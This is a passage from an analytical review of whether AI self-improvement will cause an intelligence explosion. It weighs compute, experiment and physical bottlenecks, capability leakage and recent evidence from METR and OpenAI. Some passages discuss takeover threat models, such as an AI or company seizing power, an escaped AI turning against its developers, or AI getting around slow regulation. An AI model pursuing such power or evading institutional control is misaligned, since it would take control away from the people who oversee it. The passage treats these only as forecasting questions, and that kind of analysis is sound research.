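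The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam goes further. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He holds that steady progress has required exponentially growing resources because ideas get harder to find, so better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace. He also argues that companies' impressive figures for their use of AI conceal sharply diminishing returns, and that real research is much harder than the benchmarks that forecasts rely on.

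The k used for Fermi's nuclear pile also gives a rough estimate of the effect of such a weak loop. Here, k is the amount of further improvement that each improvement sets off. If the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, k is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the smaller and smaller improvements that follow each advance add only 11% to 25% to the original gain. AI could still improve very quickly as long as companies kept adding chips, data and staff. Naam expects progress that is "incredibly rapid" by the standards of nearly any other technology.

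Naam published this on 27 September and wrote in one of his headings that there are no signs of acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR published its estimate of Anthropic's faster progress. That is a sign of acceleration at at least one leading company, and Naam's figure probably understates how strong the loop is now. The estimate doesn't refute his main claim, because a loop with k well below 1 can also produce a speed-up that later levels off. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, that he could be the next to do so, and that everyone needs better data.

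Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about who is right. He expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that discussions of safety should focus on the explosion. That is reasonable for anyone who mainly wants to know how powerful AI will eventually become. It is less helpful for anyone asking who will control it, because the length of the transition largely determines whether others can keep up.

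### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on institutions

All these arguments concern how fast AI itself improves or spreads. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, mostly expect the delay to come at a later stage. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will determine how quickly society is transformed.

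Kapoor and colleagues' position grew out of *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute that counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. The new essay sorts views of AI on a chart with two axes, which measure how seriously people take AI's potential to transform the world and how seriously they take the downstream bottlenecks. Technological determinists take only the potential seriously and think superintelligence will remove every bottleneck. Defenders of the status quo recognize the bottlenecks but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the corner for people who take both seriously.

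Kapoor and two colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. This delay is therefore partly a matter of choice, unlike the time concrete takes to set. The three are trying to shorten some of the delays their forecast depends on.

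Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously but doubt the usual evidence for it. Most evaluations use tasks whose success is easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In the first results of their own evaluations, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers by leading AI agents. Patel would answer that AI research has good measures of success and needs less open-ended judgement than most fields. But the rejected papers, unlike a speed-up measured on well-specified tasks, are direct evidence about whole research projects.

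Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework is the right way to think about AI's effects "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, which is plausible in an economy where firms must choose to adopt AI and customers must accept it.

It is much less clear that institutions would slow an AI or company trying to seize power, since it might not wait for regulatory approval. Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from slow regulation, arguing that it would keep the economy looking normal until an AI system could get around it. Both conclusions may be right, because institutions could delay the benefits of AI by decades, and that delay could hide how capable AI has become.

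### Which premise each argument attacks

Williams (2026) observes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that each claim in the fast view combines a direction with a speed. Most of the critics above accept the direction. They disagree about which part of the process is slow, and Hanson also questions whether one project could keep the gains. Each of the three arguments from this debate mainly concerns one of the fast view's four premises.

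| Argument | Premise it attacks | What it rules out if it holds alone | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottlenecks | Intelligence quickly becomes physical power | Rebuilding the physical economy within months | One project that leads in software and becomes dominant over several years |
| Capability leakage | Gains stay with the project that makes them | A lasting monopoly on the best AI | A very fast takeoff in which many take part |
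| Centaurs | Humans soon stop contributing | An early victory for AI acting without people | One company of humans and AIs that beats every other |

The full fast view needs all four premises, so any one of these arguments could defeat it if the effect were large enough. The required size is easiest to work out for leakage. On the simplified version of Solomonoff's curve, capability is proportional to 1/T, where T is the time left before the asymptote, so a follower with a delay of d is behind by a factor of 1 + d/T. The leader stays less than twice as capable as the follower only if the delay is always shorter than the time left, which means under a month in the last month and under a day in the last day. If growth is exponential instead, with capability doubling every year, a constant six-month delay keeps the leader only about 1.4 times as capable.

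Leakage also doesn't slow the takeoff, and it may speed it up. Christiano wants the leading companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. He argues in his conversation with Patel that China could otherwise steal the superintelligence in the middle of the intelligence explosion, leaving the companies unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

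Physical bottlenecks count most heavily against a scale-free takeoff, because one fixed delay is enough to break the pattern. They can also weaken the first premise, that each round of improvement is shorter than the last, if AI research itself has to wait for chips or experiments. But a delay in building factories gives everyone else time without removing a software lead, and that time helps only if they notice the lead and can respond to it.

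The centaur argument is the weakest of the three on its own. A leading AI company is already a team of humans and AIs, so the advantage of such teams wouldn't slow it down. That advantage would hinder only an AI that has escaped or turned against its developers, and only while people still improve on what AIs can do alone. If Christiano is right that the human contribution will shrink gradually, the hindrance will become small well before it disappears.

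If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the probability that all four hold would be about 41%. But they are not independent, because a loop that accelerates sharply leaves less time for leaks, makes human help a hindrance sooner and gives the leader more intelligence for getting around physical delays. The other three premises therefore depend heavily on the first, which Erdil and Naam dispute directly. Insofar as their doubt rests on a fixed stock of chips, it is a form of the physical bottlenecks argument, but the claim that ideas are getting harder to find is a separate and perhaps more damaging objection.

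### How common these arguments are

Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, offer a way to check which reasons people give. They used several language models to extract chains of reasoning about AI risk from the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of interviews with scientists, executives and writers. The updated version covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 sampled chains without reservation.

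On how quickly decisive AI capability could emerge, the study lists 21 chains on the optimistic side and 35 on the pessimistic side. Among the optimistic ones:

- Ten, from ten different speakers, say that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence.
- Four appeal to physical limits or to bottlenecks. One of these compares AI to science, which consumes exponentially more resources to produce linear output.
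- None says that humans working with AI will outperform AI alone.

The leakage argument appears once, in another part of the catalogue. The speaker holds that AI progress compounds exponentially, with no singularity at a finite date, and that open source and competition keep rivals too evenly matched for anyone to achieve "runaway dominance". In three other chains, two speakers expect rival AIs to hold one another in check. They assume a shared takeoff without arguing for one.

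The most common reason for calm in these interviews was the belief that nothing like superintelligence was in sight, rather than any of the three arguments. That belief looks much less credible now. Many of the interviews predate the systems that now do a substantial share of the leading companies' research, and podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts.

Something close to the centaur idea is very common in the same interviews, but speakers apply it to jobs. In eighteen chains, seventeen speakers say that AI will take over routine tasks while people move up to directing it. Hardly anyone seems to have applied this idea to the question of who would win a contest with a powerful AI.

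Truong and colleagues also looked for the disagreements that give rise to others. In debates about existential risk, 26% of these underlying disagreements are about forecasts, although forecasts make up only 11% of speakers' premises. Claims about cause and effect are also over-represented, while claims about values are under-represented. The researchers compare the AI pioneer Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is impossible to control, and find that four of their disagreements follow from another, about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace.

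## Whether compute and experiment time slow AI research

A company whose researchers were all AI systems would still have to train each new model before using it and test its ideas on a limited number of chips. If this work takes long enough, it limits how fast AI can improve AI inside the laboratory, however fast anyone can build chip plants and data centres. Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that a limit exists, but people disagree about whether AI would reach it after a modest speed-up or only after passing far beyond human ability.

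### Generation time

The growth formula dA/dt = k × A^p treats improvement as continuous, so each gain feeds back into research the moment it occurs. Real improvement comes in rounds. In his August 2026 analysis for Forethought, Toby Ord therefore tracks how much capability each round adds and how long it takes, which is its generation time. He proves that capability heads for a vertical asymptote if, and only if, two conditions hold:

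- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The gains add up to infinity, so that capability eventually passes every finite level.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every level by then.

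For capability to reach an asymptote, generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n years. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, though very slowly, so there is no asymptote however much each round adds, even if it multiplies capability A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years instead, the times add up to about 101 years, and there is an asymptote even if the nth round adds only 1/n to capability.

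Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the harness around a model in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months, and a successor to the lithography machines that print today's best chips could take decades. Quick improvement loops like the first cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and he expects them to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same.

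The simplified version of Solomonoff's series, in which doublings take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years and so on, reaches infinity after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four are unchanged and end after 3.75 years. The fifth also takes three months, so at year 4 capability is 32 times its starting level instead of infinite. After that, capability doubles four times a year, which is sixteenfold annual growth. A rival six months behind would stay six months behind, with a quarter of the leader's capability.

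The two curves are identical up to year 3.75, so nobody measuring capability until then could tell which one the world was on. Ord argues more generally that whether growth has an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the loop, so measurements over a limited period can provide evidence of one but can't confirm or exclude it. For example, growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third looks explosive. If the pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity.

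Even with a minimum generation time, growth could also accelerate more than the example suggests. The pace settles at four doublings a year only because each round doubles capability once. If successive rounds multiplied capability by 2, then 4, then 16, growth would keep speeding up even though every round took three months. This takeoff would not be scale-free, because a fixed delay would set the length of each round, but people living through it might not notice the difference.

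Ord finds a phase of steady growth plausible. AI research would speed up as machines took it over, settle into a much faster exponential once generation times stopped falling, and level off later. In the example with the three-month floor, the final pace is eight times the original. He doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, with many of the same dangers.

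### Returns to research effort

How far the loop accelerates before it meets a floor depends on the returns to research effort, r. Here r = λ/β, where λ is the duplication parameter and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Ord instead uses r for the exponent called p above, which equals 1 + λ − β. Both λ/β and p pass 1 when λ equals β, but the same λ/β can go with different values of p. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, λ/β is 2 and p is 1.3. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, λ/β is still 2 but p is 1.5, and growth accelerates more sharply.

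*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough review of the evidence. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. It relies mainly on estimates of r by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, which would be enough for acceleration. But the 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third is entirely above the threshold for acceleration.

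Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) to calculate how quickly fully automated research would speed up if neither compute nor data held it back. The first doubling of software efficiency would take 4.5 months, matching the recent pace, and each later doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

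The ninth doubling in this calculation takes only about two weeks. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, so a company would have to gain six doublings from each run or find most of its improvements between runs. If each run brought only one doubling, the acceleration would stop after the second doubling because of the three-month minimum, and progress would stay at 1.5 times its starting pace. The review mentions that developers can get around this limit by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training more efficient, which would shorten the runs. Nobody knows how much either can help, and the 17-month figure depends on this at least as much as on the value of r.

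The value of λ also looks suspicious. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. One likely reason is that the estimates include some of the effect of compute, which grew rapidly in the same years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the transformer as an example of an idea that brings large gains when training compute is high but fairly small ones when it is low. If growth in compute did raise the estimates, r would be lower than the historical figures when the stock of chips is fixed.

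Other errors push the estimate up or down. Most studies of r leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise the estimate. The studies also measure research effort crudely, for instance by counting the people who have published papers in a field. Economists have tested models of this kind only on growth of a few per cent a year. r seems more likely to be above 1 than below it, but nobody has measured it under the relevant conditions, where AI does the research and little new compute is added.

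### The compute objection

Suppose a company could add any number of excellent AI researchers but no chips. The researchers would still have to find out which ideas work, and in machine learning that usually means running experiments. As the easy ideas ran out, they would need more experiments for each discovery. The research group Epoch AI put this objection in a form that economists use for production from two inputs:

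Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and a is the weight on compute. The parameter ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so Y can never exceed (aK^ρ)^(1/ρ), even with unlimited numbers of perfect researchers. With a = 0.5 and K fixed at 1, that cap is 2 for ρ = −1 and 32 for ρ = −0.2. The table gives the pace of progress for different amounts of labour, where 1 is the pace before any extra labour is added.

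| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 31.6 | No cap |

Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7, taken from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. That corresponds to ρ = −0.4 and a cap just below six. Epoch AI concluded that a software-only loop would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the cap between roughly 2 and 100.

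A thousandfold increase in research labour is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that might take a person one working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a tenfold uncertainty in each direction, while the leading companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than current systems. The chips running it would also be unavailable for experiments.

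Some of the replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concern the figures from manufacturing. These figures come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold change is a huge extrapolation. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. The median guess of eight surveyed AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. Long-run estimates of ρ also tend to be closer to zero, possibly because firms learn to reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. This takes firms years, but fast-thinking AI systems might do it in weeks.

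Another reply is that research depends more on the number of experiments than on compute itself. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that efficiency doesn't increase the number of those. But the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments that the world's chips can run has fallen over the past ten years, and algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

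This is the most persuasive reply because it draws on AI research itself rather than on factories. It would be less persuasive if much of that progress came from larger training runs, as it may well have.

Forethought also argues that companies need only one good route to better AI. They might extrapolate from small experiments, design better experiments, improve the harness or use AI to generate better training data. Compute would stop the loop only if it held back all of these.

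The weakest reply is that a cap below ten is implausible. Forethought bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited intellectual labour, and concedes that a sceptic could accept a low cap and argue for it. Its best guess puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, so compute would slow the loop only in its late stages.

Even so, Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (compute multiplied by efficiency gains) could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. It would have to double about every three weeks. Forethought adds that it may not really disagree with Epoch AI about the outcome.

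### What AI companies' spending can reveal

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from AI companies instead of factories. Their 27 observations each cover one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. They measured how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If a 1% fall in the relative price of compute goes with a rise of more than 1% in compute per employee, the elasticity of substitution is above 1, meaning that companies can easily substitute between compute and employees.

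In their basic model the elasticity is 2.58, so there would be no cap. Their second model instead uses the number of near-frontier experiments as an input, defined as research compute divided by the compute used for training models, and the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

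The two models give different results because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages while taking a growing share of spending, so it was probably replacing labor. But training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If companies spent a larger share on experiments even as they became more expensive, labor was probably not a good substitute for them.

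A gap in the data makes the second result especially doubtful. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, in which research spending was a third of training spending. They applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. They therefore assume that the number of near-frontier experiments is constant, although they want to estimate its effect. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Their employee numbers also include staff who do no research.

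The theoretical part of the paper is more useful. If the elasticity is above 1, explosive growth requires only that λ exceed β, the same threshold as before. If it is below 1, explosive growth requires ideas to become easier to find as research advances. Even a constant number of human researchers would then eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

A year later, Chan and colleagues still called the evidence on compute mixed. They don't know whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. Developers can extrapolate from very small training runs, but some methods work differently at large scale. The companies have records that could answer this question. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and Ord suggests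 requiring companies to report their generation times.

Experiments also need data. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers avoid the shortage by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method may also suit AI research, because an agent can make a change and measure whether training improves. In biology, models may have to rely on slower and noisier results from the real world.

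### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed look inside a company where AI already does much of the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

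Since October 2025, the score for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably contributed in late 2025.

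*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check how well the evidence supports these findings, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

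The public data allow a milder reading. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found another pattern that fits quite well: a one-off jump when Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. With any such index, the same progress can also look linear on one natural scale and exponential on another, as Ord discusses at length. "Twice as fast" therefore describes points on this index, and a different index could give a different multiple.

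A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment, works backwards from METR's result:

1. Overall progress combines software improvements with growth in training compute. If only software sped up, it must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's estimate, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
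2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally and ρ is 0, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied labour by about 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the multiple would have to be higher still, perhaps about 10.

Cotra calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. She compares the speed-up to giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes.

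The second step assumes there is no cap, so Cotra's estimate can't be evidence against one. Staff reports don't depend on that assumption, but they don't establish whether there is a cap either. With ten times the labour, the formula gives a pace of 2.4 for ρ = −0.4, 2.8 for ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 for ρ = 0. All three are close to the range Cotra infers, and the uncertainty in METR's estimate is larger than the differences between them. The observations make a cap of 2 somewhat doubtful, but a cap just below 6 fits them about as well as no cap.

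The two values of ρ give clearly different predictions only when labour has increased a lot. With a hundred times the original labour, research runs at 3.9 times the original pace if ρ = −0.4 and 10 times if ρ = 0. METR's finding of no obvious obstacle for a year is therefore compatible with a limit soon afterwards. The finding is evidence against the view that compute had already stopped AI from speeding up research.

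### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Seventeen days after METR's assessment, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). Pachocki argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss.

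OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same unseen material from its codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

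The ratio is so high partly because there was so little progress in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an explanation that requires no feedback loop: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of ordinary human research took effect at once and the company could use compute it had been unable to exploit before.

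The date of the break fits this explanation well. If it is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a strong feedback loop should keep it falling at least as fast. The data cover less than a year since the break, which is too little to distinguish the two explanations. Both could also be true, since AI may have helped OpenAI work through the backlog.

The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its figures may not correct for this. It also admits that the amount of test material is small. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

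Two general indices of capability stay on their trends when the loss breaks from its own, which is more puzzling. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation, published on 5 December, that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output before they answer. A model can therefore be much better at prediction without an equal advantage on the tests behind the indices.

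Capability can also improve when the loss does not. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. This supports Forethought's argument about alternative routes, because OpenAI's models kept improving by another method when its pretraining stalled. A limit on one part of AI research therefore need not limit the whole.

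If the best models don't need ever larger training runs, a company with a growing stock of chips can run more experiments of nearly full size each year, which weakens the argument that compute slows AI research. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 calculations each, in many cases far fewer. But his figure covers single training runs and leaves out the experiments that came before them, which could have used much more compute.

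Pachocki expects that AI could help produce a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, and he wants companies to be able to slow that burst down. He proposes that they agree on common limits to the loss and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and he supports the search for shared measures. But he warns that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to push reinforcement learning harder. They could also spend the wait finding better ways to train the next model.

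## How quickly the physical world could be rebuilt

A company that overcame the limits on its own research and trained a superintelligence would still have to start with the world's existing factories, power stations and laboratories. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a co-author of that scenario, separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as compute, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. Someone who takes both seriously expects a gradual takeoff over decades, with AI progress and industrial growth each limiting the pace of the other. Someone who thinks AI can get around a shortage of compute still has to estimate how long the physical build-out would take.

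Turning an idea into real-world power takes materials, machines, energy, permits and experiments. Each adds delays, and faster thinking directly shortens only the time spent thinking. A project might take 100 weeks, with 60 spent thinking and 40 spent waiting for deliveries, construction and test results. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the project takes 40.6 weeks, about 2.5 times as fast. If better planning also halves the waiting, it takes 20.6 weeks, about 4.9 times as fast.

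In general, if waiting makes up a share w of the original time and thinking becomes s times faster, the speed-up is 1/(w + (1 − w)/s). The speed-up can't exceed 1/w, however large s becomes, and in the example that limit is 2.5. To finish ten times as fast, the planners would have to cut the waiting from 40 weeks to 9.4. So the argument depends on how much of the waiting is avoidable. The planners might avoid some of it by paying more to skip a queue, or by finding a cleverer design that makes a test unnecessary.

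### Learning from experiments

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) that a hypothesis about the physical world becomes knowledge only when an experiment confirms it. In his view, no amount of intelligence removes the time the experiment takes.

Luuk tests the idea with a simulated researcher who looks for improvements among 100 hypotheses. The value of each depends on which others the researcher has already adopted, and some can be tested only after others have succeeded. Most scenarios add duds, up to nine for every real hypothesis. At each step the researcher picks one hypothesis and spends a fixed amount of time testing it. The researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, which represents intelligence, and otherwise picks at random.

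If a share r of the available hypotheses would bring an improvement, the chance of picking a good one is β + (1 − β)r. A more intelligent researcher therefore finds the next improvement faster by a factor of

M = [β_high + (1 − β_high)r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)r]

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. M is then about 1.7 if half the hypotheses are good and about 4.8 if one in ten is. As the share of good hypotheses approaches zero, M approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9.

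The six scenarios vary the time per test, the number of duds, how much the researcher knows at the start, and whether ten crucial steps need slow authorisation. In the easiest one, where the researcher starts with 70% of the knowledge and there are no added duds, superintelligence makes the search only 1.8 times as fast. When Luuk adds three duds per real hypothesis, it makes the search 7.5 times as fast. The advantage grows because the ordinary researcher now wastes most of their time on duds, while the superintelligent researcher's time only rises from 12 steps to 13.

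Luuk presents this as a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeoff. If the remaining problems are easy, superintelligence has little to speed up. If they are hard, it helps a lot but doesn't shorten the tests. In Luuk's physical scenario, where each test takes 100 units of time, even a researcher who always picks the best hypothesis needs 902 units to finish. The same researcher needs only 9.4 units when a test takes one unit, as in software.

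The floor on progress is an assumption of the model, since Luuk fixes the time per test in advance. The cap of nine also comes from the chosen values of β. When the comparison is with a "naive" researcher, whose β is 0.009, the cap is 100 and the simulated advantage reaches 55. The 902 units are only about nine tests, so the programme would take about two months if each test takes a week and nine years if each takes a year. The simulation can't be used to decide between those cases, which are the ones people disagree about.

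The model also leaves out ways a clever researcher might save time, such as designing a quicker test, settling several questions with one experiment or running many experiments side by side. Luuk answers that running tests in parallel has limited value because discoveries build on one another. That is often true, but the simulation runs until the researcher has found every improvement within reach, and a project that wants a particular weapon doesn't need every discovery in the field.

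Luuk's better evidence is how long real research takes. A new drug needs days or weeks for synthesis, weeks or months for toxicity tests, and years for clinical trials. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. Luuk concedes that software is an exception, since its tests run at the speed of computers. The argument also would not apply to an attack that needs no new physical knowledge.

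### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), reaches a more optimistic conclusion from similar premises. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, much as a general might ask how much extra pilots help an air force that has run out of planes. His guess is that five things limit the help:

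- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
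- Physical laws set absolute limits, for instance on how many transistors fit on a chip.

Amodei expects AI to be "heavily bottlenecked" at first but to find more and more ways around several of these limits over time. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments today might develop a laboratory method to replace them. It might also help build a larger particle accelerator.

Amodei applies this to biology, where he used to work. He thinks that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck. Many don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind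 the gene-editing tool CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. Amodei concludes that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. On Cotra's yardstick, that is about ten years of progress at the old pace per calendar year.

By the formula above, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up less than a tenth of the time biologists now need. CRISPR supports Amodei, because for most of those 25 years biologists seem to have lacked only the idea. But he picked his examples from discoveries that turned out to have been overlooked. Once AI has worked through the overlooked ideas, the next ones may need instruments and measurements that nobody has yet. Discoveries also have to go through clinical trials before they become treatments.

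Others think Amodei is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on LessWrong, one reader doubts anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of his bottlenecks. This objection is fair, and Amodei concedes much of it when he distinguishes the short run from the long run. But it leaves open how long it would take to get around the bottlenecks.

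Simulation is the most obvious way to avoid physical tests. An AI might calculate how a material or molecule behaves instead of making it. This works best where experimenters have already made many measurements. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that laboratories had collected over about fifty years. In a field without such a record, the AI would first have to get the measurements made. Simulations of anything new also need to be checked against experiments, so simulation could remove many tests from a project, but probably not the last few.

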